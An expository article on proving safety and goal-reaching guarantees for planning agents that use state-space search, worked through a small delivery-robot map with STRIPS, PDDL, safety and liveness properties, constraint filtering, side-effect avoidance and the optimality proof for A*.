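# Safety and goal guarantees for agents that plan by state-space search

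## State-space search agents and the form of a guarantee

A state-space search agent is a program that chooses its actions by exploring a model of the states it could reach, then executes the plan it has found. The idea belongs to automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence. Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to Shakey, a wheeled robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Shakey found its way between rooms and pushed boxes. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) traces both the search algorithm A* and the planning program STRIPS to that project.

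Because the agent computes a plan before acting on it, a designer can try to prove beforehand, for example, that the plan never enters a state the designer has ruled out, or that it ends at the goal. Such proofs exist, and some are quite simple, but all of them depend on conditions that take some care to state.

### The model and the robot

*Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) gives the textbook definition. A model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition model γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. If γ(s, a) is undefined, a is not applicable in s, meaning the agent cannot take it. Each action also has a cost, which can represent money, time or anything else worth minimizing.

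The definition makes the strong assumptions that nothing changes unless the agent acts, that there is no clock, and that every action has exactly one outcome. Ghallab and colleagues know that real environments break these assumptions, but they think a model with errors can still be the right choice if the errors are rare and do little damage, since richer models are harder to build and reason with.

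The example from here on is a delivery robot. Its world has eight states, S, A, B, C, D, G, X and P, one for each location. The robot starts at S and has to reach G. From S it can move to A or B. From A it can move to X or P, and from X to G. From B it can move to C, then to D, then to G. Each of these moves costs 1. A lift also runs directly from B to G at a cost of 5. P leads only to itself. All moves are one-way. A safety constraint forbids the robot from ever entering X.

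A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, each of them applicable in the state that the one before it leads to. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. Three plans take the robot from S to G:

- S-A-X-G, at a cost of 3
- S-B-C-D-G, at a cost of 4
- S-B-G, by the lift, at a cost of 6

In the textbook definition a solution is any plan whose last state satisfies the goal. By that standard S-A-X-G is a solution, and the best of the three. To exclude it one has to look at the states in between as well, so the robot needs a fuller specification, by which planners mean the formal statement of the goal and of the safety constraints. The robot's specification is: end at G, and let no state on the way be X. (Constraints can also concern the order of events, such as "visit C before D", and these need a temporal language.)

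Unlike a plan, a policy assigns an action to each state the agent may meet. The difference hardly matters for the robot, because each move has one outcome, but it matters a lot when a move can have several. Planners then look for strong policies, which reach the goal within a bounded number of steps whatever happens, or strong cyclic policies, which eventually reach it if repeating a move in the same state eventually produces each of its possible outcomes.

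### Writing the model down

Realistic problems have too many states to list by hand. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of a toy harbour with two robots, three docks, three piles and three containers. Its variables have 1,019,215,872 possible combinations of values, of which fewer than 750 correspond to situations that can occur. Planners therefore work from a description of the actions and compute states as they need them.

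Most of them use a form descended from the one that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) proposed for the robot Shakey in *STRIPS*. An action has a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. The robot's move from S to A has the precondition at(S), deletes at(S) and adds at(A). Facts on neither list stay as they were. In an earlier system by their colleague Cordell Green, the programmer had to supply special axioms to establish that boxes stay where they are when the robot drives off. This convention, now called the "STRIPS assumption", avoided that, but it also means that leaving an effect out of the description amounts to assuming it doesn't happen. If the parcel tends to fall off at C and nobody wrote that into the move from B to C, the parcel is still on board in the model.

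PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the common notation for such descriptions. The committee of a 1998 planning competition produced its manual, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, in *PDDL*. The robot's problem looks roughly like this, with the costs left out:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (path ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?from)) (at ?to)))

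(:init (at S) (path S A) (path S B) (path A X) ...)
(:goal (at G))
```

Nothing in these lines keeps the robot out of X. The original language had a feature called "safety constraints", but the subset for the 2000 competition dropped it along with other unused features, according to ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, a list on the site of the field's main conference. The guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* notes that most planners support only the STRIPS part of the language or a little more. A designer using such a planner can still enforce the constraint, for instance by deleting the line (path A X), but has to remember to do it.

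### Searching the model

A forward search explores the model outwards from the initial state. It keeps a search frontier, which is a collection of partial plans it has not yet extended, each stored with the state it leads to. At the start, the frontier holds only the empty plan, which leaves the robot at S. The search takes an entry off the frontier and checks whether its state meets the goal. If not, the search expands the entry by adding one longer plan to the frontier for each applicable action.

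For the robot, expanding S gives entries for A and B. Expanding A gives entries for P and X, and a search that enforces the constraint immediately discards the entry for X. Expanding B gives C and, by the lift, G. Breadth-first search takes the plan with the fewest actions first, so it stops here and returns the lift route, which has a cost of 6. Uniform-cost search takes the lowest-cost entry first, so it continues through C and D and returns the route with a cost of 4.

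A search over eight states needs no more guidance than that, but in larger models the search usually relies on a heuristic, a function h that estimates the remaining cost to the goal from each state s. The heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates, meaning that 0 ≤ h(s) ≤ h\*(s) for every state, where h\*(s) is the true least remaining cost. For the robot, the fewest moves left to G is an admissible heuristic, since every move costs at least 1. It gives 1 for B (one ride in the lift), while the true cost is 3. A heuristic based only on the lift would give 5 for B, so it would not be admissible. A\* adds the heuristic to the cost so far, and it is guaranteed to find a cheapest plan only if the heuristic is admissible.

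Three properties of a search matter for guarantees, and people often run them together.

A search is sound if every plan it returns is correct for the given model and specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always answers "no plan" is sound because it never returns an incorrect plan.

A search is complete if it returns a plan whenever one exists. Hill climbing, which always moves to the neighbour with the lowest estimate and never goes back, is not complete. For example, if the heuristic is the exact remaining cost on a map that ignores the ban on X, the estimate is 2 for A and 3 for B, so the search moves to A. It then discards X, moves to P, which leads only back to itself, and reports failure, although two permitted routes to G exist. If a complete search starting from A instead of S reports failure, the model contains no permitted route from A to G.

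The plan a search returns is optimal if no plan that meets the specification costs less. S-A-X-G costs less than S-B-C-D-G, but it does not count because it does not meet the specification. The lift route is a correct answer from a sound search, but it is not optimal.

### Safe states and dead ends

The remaining terms apply to states. A safe state is one from which some policy avoids every forbidden state forever. A goal-reachable state is one from which the agent can reach the goal without breaking a constraint. A dead end is any state that is not goal-reachable. The following classification of the robot's states assumes that a run ends when it reaches G.

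| State | Moves to | Safe? | Goal-reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A, B | yes | yes |
| A | X, P | yes | no (dead end) |
| B | C, G | yes | yes |
| C | D | yes | yes |
| D | G | yes | yes |
| G | none | yes | yes |
| P | P | yes | no (dead end) |
| X | G | no | no (dead end) |

A is safe because the robot can go from A to P and stay there for ever. But the only way from A to G runs through X, so A is a dead end, and a robot that has turned towards A has already failed at its task without breaking any rule.

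Without P, the only move from A would lead into X. A would still not be forbidden, but it would be safe only if the robot could stop there, which not every machine can do. *Real-Time Planning for Robots* (Cserna, 2019) uses a racetrack problem in which a vehicle can change its speed in each direction by at most one unit per step. A fast vehicle close to a wall has not yet crashed, but every sequence of moves open to it ends in a crash. A search that checks only whether the next state is forbidden will not avoid such positions.

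Authors use these words differently. In Cserna's dissertation, a "safe" state is one that the user has marked as a hint that the goal is probably reachable from it. In the racetrack problem, those are the states with zero velocity. This meaning is closer to "goal-reachable" than to "safe" in the sense above, and P would be a poor candidate for Cserna's "safe" label.

### Never something bad, eventually something good

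The two columns of the table reflect an old distinction in the theory of programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, every run that violates the property has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can turn into a run satisfying the property. "Never enter X" is a safety property because once the robot has entered X, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

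A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence can be extended to one that satisfies the property. "Eventually reach G" is a liveness property because, however long the robot has gone without reaching G, a sequence in which it arrives next is still conceivable. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the robot's specification, these are staying out of X and reaching G.

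"Safety" is a technical term here, and a safety property need not involve harm. Serving customers in the order they arrived, for example, is a safety property. If G were a hospital ward waiting for blood, the harm would come from the agent never arriving, which is a failure of liveness.

The safety and goal guarantees also need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, which is a set of states that contains the starting state and no forbidden states, and that the plan never leaves. For the plan S-B-C-D-G, the set {S, B, C, D, G} is an invariant. A goal proof needs a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever, such as the number of moves left, which goes 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this plan. An invariant alone doesn't prove progress, because a plan that starts at P and stays there has the invariant {P} but never reaches G.

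This is why an agent that never moves may satisfy every safety constraint. The robot with the empty plan stays at S and never enters X, but it delivers nothing. Katoen (2007) writes in *Safety and Liveness Properties* that "doing nothing easily fulfills a safety property." In *Session 9 Liveness*, Leslie Lamport gives the example of an algorithm that must never let two processes into a critical section at once. It trivially meets this requirement if it lets none in. An agent that does move can also stay safe without reaching its goal. In one of Cserna's test problems, a grid has moving obstacles and a few bunkers where nothing can hit the agent, and an agent that cannot look far enough ahead may stay among the safe positions and never reach the goal. Cserna calls this trade-off between safety and reaching the goal fundamental.

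Doing nothing is safe for the robot because nothing in its model changes unless it moves, but a vehicle at speed cannot stay safe by doing nothing. Doing nothing also violates safety when there is a deadline. "Reach G within four moves" is a safety property because one can tell after four moves whether the robot has satisfied it, and an idle robot has not. Lamport considers "eventually" a useful compromise because proofs about exact times are seldom worth the effort, and a program that never finishes will also miss every deadline.

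Lamport also points out that watching a run can never establish that the good thing will not happen; one has to know what is generating the run. An observer who sees the robot sitting in P learns only that it has not arrived yet. The transition model shows that P leads only to P, and that the robot could no longer complete its task once it entered A. Whether a state is a dead end is therefore a fact about the model, and the search can identify dead ends only as accurately as the model allows.

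### Four premises

Every guarantee for a state-space search agent has the same general form. If the model is right, the specification matches its author's intent, the search is sound, and the executor (the part of the agent that carries out the plan in the world) follows the plan, then the constraints hold and the agent reaches the goal.

Suppose the search has returned the plan S-B-C-D-G. Because the search is sound, the plan's states in the model avoid X and end at G. As Ghallab and colleagues explain, the model is right if, whenever an action is applicable in a state, performing the corresponding activity in the corresponding real situation produces the situation that γ predicts. So if the robot really is at S and the executor performs the first move, the robot really is at B, and the same reasoning applies to the moves to C, D and G. The specification premise then lets us conclude that,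 because the robot avoided X and arrived at G, it did what we wanted.

The guarantee does not assume that the search is complete. Completeness affects whether the search finds a plan to which the guarantee can apply. A robot whose search is sound but incomplete may fail to find a plan even when one exists, and so remain at S, safe but without reaching its goal.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold.

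- The model: workmen have diverted the passage from C to D through X, and nobody has updated the map. The plan S-B-C-D-G is faultless in the model and takes the robot into X.
- The specification: the designer wanted the parcel at G and wrote only that the robot must be there. The robot arrives without the parcel and meets the specification in full.
- The search: through a programming slip, it checks only the last state of a plan against the ban on X. It returns S-A-X-G, as the cheapest route.
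- The executor: the plan is right, but at S the steering slips and the robot rolls to A. It can still keep out of X by going to P, and it can no longer deliver.

The outcome does not always make clear which premise has failed. Fikes and Nilsson report that when Shakey carried out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner expected, and that the robot's world model, its effectors, or both could be at fault. Ghallab and colleagues call any planning model "necessarily an imperfect approximation". Taken literally, this means the model premise is never quite true, and the practical question is whether the model's errors affect anything the plan depends on.

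The SRI group responded by separating the planner from the executor and checking the plan as it ran. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe a system in which STRIPS produces the plan and a second program, PLANEX, supervises its execution. For each point in the plan, PLANEX has a list of the facts that must hold for the rest to succeed. After each step, it looks for the latest point whose facts are all true and continues from there. If it finds none, it calls for a new plan. A delivery robot that has slid to A would fail this check at once, since every remaining step of its plan starts from somewhere else. The planner would then search from A and find no plan, because A is a dead end. PLANEX also assumes that the sensors' reports are correct. If the robot is at A but its sensors report B, the check passes and the executor tries to drive on to C from the wrong place.

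## How safety constraints are stated and built into the search

The simplest safety constraints, such as the ban on X, name states that the agent must never enter. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) write such a constraint as a formula φ that must be false in the initial state and after every action in the plan. For the robot, φ is at(X), so no plan complies if the robot starts in X.

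A designer could instead list the moves to avoid, such as "at A, do not go to X". On the robot's current map, this has the same effect as banning the state X. But if someone later opens a passage from D to X, the list won't cover that move, while the ban will. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023) changed a robot planner called Tumato for this reason in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*. Originally, the designer had to find every combination of state and action that could lead somewhere unsafe, which they consider error-prone. In their version, the designer describes the unsafe states and the planner works out the combinations.

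### Checking every transition

A forward search can enforce a state constraint by evaluating φ in the new state each time it generates a transition, and discarding the new entry if φ is true. This test is enough to guarantee that any plan the search returns satisfies the constraint.

**Theorem.** Suppose φ is false in the initial state, and the search discards every generated transition that leads to a state where φ is true. Then every plan it returns complies with the constraint, regardless of search order.

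**Proof.** By induction on the number of actions in a frontier entry. The entry with no actions visits only the initial state, so it complies. An entry with n + 1 actions arises only when the search extends an entry with n actions. The shorter entry complies by the induction hypothesis, and the search has just checked the one state that is new, so the longer entry complies too. Every plan that the search returns was an entry on the frontier. ∎

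The proof doesn't depend on which entry the search takes next, so a bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make its plans unsafe. The proof does require the search to check every state along a plan. Some planners store frequently used sequences of actions and treat each one as a single step. If a planner stored "A to G by way of X" and checked G but not X, the theorem would no longer apply.

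Filtering also loses no compliant plans, because every prefix of a compliant plan is itself compliant. In effect, the search explores a smaller model without the violating transitions, so an algorithm that is complete or optimal on every model remains so on this one. A heuristic that is admissible for the original model stays admissible, since removing transitions cannot lower the true remaining cost.

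A designer can also move the test into the model by adding "φ is false" to the precondition of every action and to the goal. The goal needs it because no later action tests the last state. This allows the same plans as filtering during the search, but it performed much worse when Steinmetz and colleagues tried both on 573 solvable tasks where any compliant plan would do. The planner with the extra preconditions solved 43 tasks, while the one that filtered during the search solved 271. Much of the gap comes from preprocessing, because the planner has to expand the negated formula separately for every action.

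### What the ban costs

The ban on X raises the cost of the cheapest plan from 3 to 4 and makes A a dead end.

A plain filter finds the dead end only by expanding A, discarding X and then expanding P. That takes two expansions on the robot's map, but in a large model the region behind such a state can be enormous. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore look for traps. A trap is a set of states in which any goal state violates the constraint, and any transition out of the set starts or ends in a violating state. No compliant plan can therefore lead from inside the set to the goal. {A, P} is a trap because it doesn't contain G and its only exit leads to X. Once this trap has been identified, the search can discard A immediately without losing any compliant plans.

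In tests on 290 tasks that had no compliant plan, with 30 minutes for each, plain filtering proved 83 unsolvable and the best variant with traps proved 139 unsolvable. The benefit depends on the domain. In three of the domains with solvable tasks, the only states that the constraint turned into dead ends were ones that already violated it, so looking for traps there only added overhead.

Safety constraints can rule out every action in some states. Vermaelen and Holvoet describe a five-by-five grid whose outer cells are unsafe. A robot moving right may drift into the row above or below. Their planner permits an action only if every possible outcome is safe, so it forbids this move next to the unsafe edge, where the robot could drift out of the safe area. Many cells then have no permitted action. Since the planner must supply an action for every valid state, it returns no policy unless the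 designer adds the assumption that the robot is never in those cells.

### Bans and penalties

The ban on X is a hard constraint, which means that any plan that enters X is invalid. The alternative is to leave X in the model and add a penalty p for entering it. S-A-X-G then costs 3 + p, and the best route that avoids X costs 4.

With p = 0.5, the optimal plan goes through X and costs 3.5. With p = 2, going through X costs 5, so the robot takes the permitted route. If the passage from C to D closes, the best permitted route is the lift, which costs 6, so a penalty of 2 no longer keeps the robot out of X. If the robot starts at A, every route to G runs through X. An optimal search will then return a plan through X however large the finite penalty, whereas a filtered search would report that there is no plan.

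A large enough penalty works if a permitted route exists. A cheapest plan never has to visit a state twice, so on a map with eight states it has at most seven moves. No move costs more than 5, so the cheapest permitted plan costs at most 35, and a penalty above 35 makes every route through X more expensive. This argument requires the designer to know a bound on the costs and the search to be optimal, neither of which the filtering theorem needs. A search that stops at the first plan it finds might return S-A-X-G even with a penalty of 1,000.

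Unlike bans, penalties can rank bad outcomes. If every route breaks some rule, a planner with hard constraints has no way to choose the least harmful one. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, decided against giving their agent a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. They concede that constraints are less expressive. But a utility function turns planning into optimization, and in the worst case the agent has to examine every plan to find the best. Their agent instead accepts any plan that meets the constraints and reaches the goal. They leave open how to handle trade-offs efficiently.

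### Adding memory

Many rules concern the order of events. For example, whether a cleaning robot may leave a room depends on whether it has cleaned the room, which can't be determined from its current position.

A rule that depends on the history of a run can still be a safety property. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls the beginning of a run a "bad prefix" if it contains a violation that no continuation can undo. For the rule "enter G only after a scan at C", a bad prefix is any sequence in which the robot reaches G without having scanned at C. A constraint on single states is the special case in which a bad prefix can be recognized from its last state alone.

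The standard method is to add memory to the state until the last state is always enough to check the rule. Suppose the robot has a scan action that costs 1, can be taken only at C, and leaves the robot at C. We add one bit to the state, which is 0 before the scan and 1 after it. There are now at most 16 states instead of 8, each a pair such as (B, 0), and the rule becomes a ban on the single state (G, 0).

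The filter discards the lift from (B, 0) because it leads to (G, 0). It permits driving from (C, 0) to (D, 0), but discards the next move, which would also enter (G, 0). The only remaining route is S-B-C, scan, D-G, with a path cost of 5. Of the 16 states, the filtered search can reach nine: S, A, P, B, C and D without a scan, and C, D and G with one. The new rule makes (D, 0) a new dead end, where the robot is safe only if it can stop.

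The search must also include the bit when it checks for repeated states, which most searches skip. If it identifies states by location alone, a scan appears to lead from C back to C, so the search discards the resulting state and wrongly reports that there is no plan. This makes the search incomplete, though it is still sound.

This method works for any safety property that a deterministic automaton with finitely many states can describe. Such an automaton reads the states of a run one at a time. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to rebuild it so that it rejects a run only when it reads a state for which it has no transition. The planner then needs to remember only the automaton's current state, so an automaton with k states multiplies the size of the planning problem by at most k. For "enter G only after a scan", k is 2. Some safety properties have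 no such automaton. "Never make more deliveries than pick-ups" requires a count with no upper limit, so finite memory can enforce it only up to some cap.

### Formulas about the past

Designers usually write the rule in a temporal logic and have a program work out what must be remembered to check it, rather than writing an automaton by hand. *Shielded FOND* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) uses pure-past linear temporal logic, in which a formula refers only to the present and the past. It has two basic temporal operators. "Yesterday a" means that a held one step ago, and it is false in the first state. "a since b" means that b held at some point and a has held in every state after that. These can be used to define "once a" (a held at some point up to now) and "historically a" (a has held all along).

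Bonassi and colleagues call a formula a shield if it must be true after every prefix of a run, including the initial state alone. (The term more often means a component that blocks any action that would break a constraint, whatever proposed the action.) Formulas used this way can express every safety property that ordinary linear temporal logic can express over finite runs. The scan rule becomes "if the robot is at G, then once scanned".

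To evaluate "a since b", the planner splits it into a part about the present and a part about the past:

a since b = b, or (a and yesterday (a since b))

The formula is true now if b is true now, or if a is true now and the formula was true one step ago. So the planner needs to store only one bit, the formula's value in the previous state. Suppose the robot may enter G only if the parcel has stayed sealed since the scan, and the seal breaks on the way to D.

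| State | Sealed (a) | Just scanned (b) | Stored bit | a since b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | yes | no | no | no |
| B | yes | no | no | no |
| C | yes | no | no | no |
| C, after the scan | yes | yes | no | yes |
| D, seal broken | no | no | yes | no |
| G | no | no | no | no |

The stored bit in each row is the last entry of the row above. In the last row the robot is at G and the formula is false, so the plan violates the constraint. A longer formula needs one bit for each "yesterday" part that the splitting produces, and the splitting takes time linear in the formula's length.

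Bonassi and colleagues apply this to fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, where an action may have several outcomes and the agent sees which one occurred. They compare three ways of giving the constraint to an ordinary planner that can only plan to reach a goal.

The baseline makes the constraint part of the goal, which becomes "reach G, with the constraint true in every state along the way". The search can still continue past a violation, but every state it explores after that is a dead end.

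Violation detection adds the constraint to the precondition of every action and to the goal. A run can still enter a violating state, but no action can be applied there.

Regression computes, before an action is taken, whether the constraint will be true afterwards. If an action deletes *a* whenever *c* is true and never adds *a*, *a* will be true afterwards exactly when *a* is true and *c* is false now. The stored bits are even easier to predict, since "yesterday (*a* since *b*)" will be true after the action exactly when "*a* since *b*" is true now. The encoding adds the resulting condition to the action's precondition, once for each possible outcome, so no action can lead to a violating state. Bonassi and colleagues consider this necessary for an agent that acts while it plans, because such an agent can't undo a violation.

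They prove all three encodings correct, meaning that the encoded problem has a solution exactly if the original has one that obeys the constraint. The difference is in the amount of work. Their benchmark has 56 instances, with 24 in a new cleaning domain, 16 in a version of Blocksworld and 16 in which a robot delivers coffee. The constraints are of four types:

- a condition on every state, such as keeping at least two levels of battery
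- a fixed order for the subgoals
- a condition on an event, such as leaving a room only once it is clean
- a limit on waiting, such as being fully charged at least once in every four states

Since "yesterday" is false in the first state, the paper's formula for the charging rule also requires the robot to start with a full battery, which a designer might not have intended.

Given up to 900 seconds per instance, the myND planner solved 31 instances with the baseline, 52 with violation detection and 47 with regression. On the charging rule, the baseline expanded 6,228 nodes on average and violation detection about 900. Regression usually expanded slightly fewer nodes than violation detection but was slower, because it added up to 17,332 auxiliary rules for the planner to evaluate, compared with an average of 41 for violation detection. These results cover only one planner and three domains,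 but they suggest that checking a constraint during the search is much better than checking it at the end, and that predicting violations one step earlier may not be worth the extra computation when the search takes place offline.

Writing constraints about the past also has a theoretical advantage. FOND planning is EXPTIME-complete for goals in pure-past logic, so in the worst case it needs time exponential in the size of the problem. For goals in LTLf, the usual future-looking logic for finite runs, it is 2EXPTIME-complete, and the worst case is doubly exponential. Bonassi and colleagues note that the two logics can express the same properties, so the gap must come from the length of the formulas. No fast translation from the future form to the past form can exist, because it would give both problems the same complexity, and the two classes are provably different. A designer therefore benefits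 only if the constraint has a reasonably short past form, as the rules in the benchmark do.

### Constraints nobody listed

The constraints described so far require the designer to know what to forbid. Weld and Etzioni were concerned with harms the designer hasn't anticipated. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it deletes irreplaceable files that had no backup. They propose two conditions that protect whatever is already in place.

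The condition dont-disturb(C) requires that if C is true of something in the initial state, it stays true of that thing after every action. In the disk example, C is "f is on tape or f still exists", for any file f, including files the designer has never heard of. The agent doesn't have to repair anything, so it isn't in violation if some files are already lost. This makes the condition weaker than "C must always be true". It also means that any set of dont-disturb conditions is consistent, since doing nothing satisfies them all, whereas it is undecidable in general whether a set of ordinary constraints in first-order logic is consistent.

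When the planner considers an action that threatens such a condition, it has four options. It can ignore the threat if the harmful effect was already true at the start, prevent the circumstances that cause the effect if it is conditional, or satisfy the condition in another way. Otherwise, it must reject the action. In the disk example, the file exists and deletion is unconditional, so the planner has to copy the file to tape first or leave it alone. Once the initial state is fixed, dont-disturb is a state constraint on the things that C was true of, so the filtering theorem applies to it.

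The weaker condition restore(C) only has to hold when the plan ends. For example, an agent may decompress a file to search it, as long as it compresses the file again. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore, so the agent will refuse an order rather than destroy a file, but it will carry out an order that leaves a mess. Their planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up. If it chooses an action whose mess can't be undone, it won't go back and look for a cleaner alternative. They report that this didn't occur in the cases they examined, where most actions were reversible.

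The designer still has to name C. The framework also assumes that the agent has complete information and that only the agent changes the world. It doesn't limit how much of a resource the agent uses up, and it doesn't cover harm the agent could have prevented but did not cause.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, drop C and define a side effect as any change to a fact outside the goal. A planner can then look for a plan that changes as few of these facts as possible. To do this with standard software, they extend the planning problem so that, after reaching the goal, the planner must go through all the facts outside it and add a penalty of 1 for each one that has changed. Ordinary actions carry no penalty, so a plan with the lowest total penalty has the fewest side effects, however long it is.

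Counting changed facts treats all changes as equally bad. Klassen and colleagues therefore also count the goals that other agents could have reached before the plan but can't reach after it. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. The direct route blocks all three of the goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a plan that uses this well blocks only one goal. A third measure counts the other agents' existing plans that no longer work. The better plan still breaks two of these, because the raccoon has to find another way to its fountain.

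In five of the twelve test problems (three of which differ only in irrelevant objects), an ordinary plan blocked at least one of the listed goals. Plans that minimized blocked goals blocked none, except in the truck example. These plans took longer to compute, and for the truck the time rose from half a second to 38 seconds. Minimizing changed facts was a poor substitute. In one problem, it reduced the changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

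These methods all minimize side effects, so they work like a penalty, and if every plan for the goal has a terrible side effect, the planner still returns one of those plans. The measures also compare only the state before the plan with the state after it. For the delivery robot, all three routes to G have the same side effect, which is that the robot is no longer at S. Minimizing changed facts therefore does not steer the robot away from X, and neither does a restore condition, but dont-disturb("the robot is not at X") does keep it out. Counting blocked goals still requires someone to write a list, in this case of the goals that the other agents might have.

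No method in this family can detect a change that the model has no fact for. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, the planner can avoid breaking a vase only if the model distinguishes broken vases from whole ones. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, regard incomplete models as inevitable outside controlled settings. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect that people may leave more out of their goals when models are learned from data, because they won't know everything that such a model allows the agent to change. They add that a learned model may also contain many more facts than a person would write down, so a planner could detect side effects that its users had not thought of.

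## What the choice of search algorithm does and does not guarantee

The filtering theorem holds for any order of expansion, so the choice of algorithm does not affect whether a returned plan is safe. The algorithm does determine whether the search finds a plan, how long the robot waits for it and the plan's path cost.

### Five algorithms on the same map

In the comparison below, the robot's heuristic values are 3 for S, 2 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C, 1 for D, 2 for P and 0 for G. All except the value for P are the true costs of reaching G on a map without the ban on X. No route leads from P to G, so 2 is far too low for P, but an admissible heuristic may underestimate by any amount.

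Depth-limited search follows one path at a time and backtracks after a fixed number of moves. Greedy best-first search takes the entry with the lowest heuristic value, without counting the plan's cost so far. Beam search searches one level at a time, keeping only the best few entries at each level and permanently discarding the rest. A\* takes the entry with the lowest f, the sum of the cost so far and the heuristic value.

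The table assumes a finite model, filtered transitions, a check for repeated states and finite heuristic values.

| Algorithm | Sound? | Complete? | Optimal? | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | yes | yes | only if all actions cost the same | lift route, cost 6 |
| Depth-limited | yes | only if some plan fits within the limit | no | no plan with a limit of 1; lift route with a limit of 2 |
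| Greedy best-first | yes | yes | no | lift route, cost 6 |
| Beam | yes | no | no | no plan with a width of 1; lift route with a width of 2 |
| A\* | yes | yes | yes, if the heuristic is admissible | S-B-C-D-G, cost 4 |

Beam search with a width of 1 fails on this map just as hill climbing does, because it keeps A, discards B and gets stuck at P. Greedy best-first search also follows the misleading heuristic at first and wastes two expansions on A and P, but it keeps B on the frontier, so it then expands B and finds the lift.

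The name given to a search can hide this difference. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), a language model proposes partial solutions to a puzzle and rates them. The paper calls its search for one of the puzzles breadth-first, but the search keeps only the five best candidates at each step. That makes it a beam search, which can fail even when the puzzle has a solution.

Completeness also takes memory. Breadth-first search, greedy best-first search and A\* store every state they visit, while a depth-first search stores little more than its current path. Iterative deepening runs a depth-limited search with a limit of 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, until it finds a plan or runs out of states. Ghallab and colleagues note that it has the same guarantees as breadth-first search and needs much less memory, but can take far longer if many paths lead to the same state. They say planners most often use greedy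 best-first search when a plan needn't be optimal, because it usually explores far fewer paths than A\*.

### Why A\* finds a cheapest plan

Here is A\* on the robot's map. When two entries have the same f, it takes the older one.

| Entry taken | New entries, with f | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S | A: 1 + 2 = 3; B: 1 + 3 = 4 | A 3, B 4 |
| A | P: 2 + 2 = 4; X discarded | B 4, P 4 |
| B | C: 2 + 2 = 4; G by the lift: 6 + 0 = 6 | P 4, C 4, G 6 |
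| P | P again at a higher cost, discarded | C 4, G 6 |
| C | D: 3 + 1 = 4 | D 4, G 6 |
| D | G: 4 + 0 = 4, replacing the lift route | G 4 |
| G | goal reached, cost 4 | |

After the third row, the frontier holds a correct plan, the lift route. A\* doesn't return it yet, because it tests for the goal only when it takes an entry off the frontier, and two other entries have a lower f. An implementation that stopped as soon as it generated a goal state would return the lift route and lose the guarantee.

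**Theorem.** Suppose the filtered model has finitely many states, every action has a positive cost, and the heuristic h is admissible. If a permitted plan exists, A\* returns one with the lowest total cost.

**Proof.** Let K be the cost of a lowest-cost permitted plan, and let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the states it visits. Until A\* takes a goal entry off the frontier, the frontier always contains an entry that reaches one of these states at the lowest possible cost. To see this, let sᵢ be the first state in the list that A\* has not yet expanded from a lowest-cost entry. If i = 0, the entry is the empty plan, which is still on the frontier. Otherwise A\* has expanded sᵢ₋₁ from a lowest-cost entry, which produced an entry for sᵢ. No route to sᵢ can cost less, since that would bring the cost of the whole plan below K. A\* drops an entry only when it has another for the same state that costs no more,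 so a lowest-cost entry for sᵢ is still on the frontier.

Let g be the cost of that entry. The least remaining cost from sᵢ is K − g, so admissibility gives h(sᵢ) ≤ K − g, and the entry's f = g + h(sᵢ) is at most K. Any entry that reaches the goal at a cost above K has an f above K, because h is never negative. A\* therefore takes the entry for sᵢ before any such goal entry, so the first goal entry it takes must have cost K.

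The search also has to end. Since every action has a positive cost, a plan that returns to a state it has already visited costs more than the earlier entry for that state, and A\* drops it. Only finitely many plans visit no state twice. ∎

The proof uses admissibility only in its second paragraph. The other two paragraphs hold for any heuristic with finite values, so A\* with an inadmissible but finite heuristic loses its guarantee of optimality but is still complete.

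Suppose someone sets h(C) to 10, when the true remaining cost is 2. Expanding B now gives C an f of 12, while the lift route still has an f of 6. A\* expands P, then takes the lift route off the frontier and returns it. This plan costs 2 more than the optimal plan but still avoids X.

An overestimate doesn't always change the answer. With h(C) = 3, the entry for C has an f of 5, which is below 6, and A\* finds the route that costs 4. Ghallab and colleagues also state that if h never overestimates by more than ε, the plan costs at most ε more than the lowest-cost one. With h(C) = 10, ε is 8, so the plan could cost up to 12 under this bound, but the one A\* finds costs 6.

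An infinite value causes a worse error, because planners use infinity to mark a state as a dead end and then discard it. If h(B) were infinite, the search would discard B and report that no plan exists. The robot would stay safely at S even though there are two permitted routes to G.

### Where admissible heuristics come from

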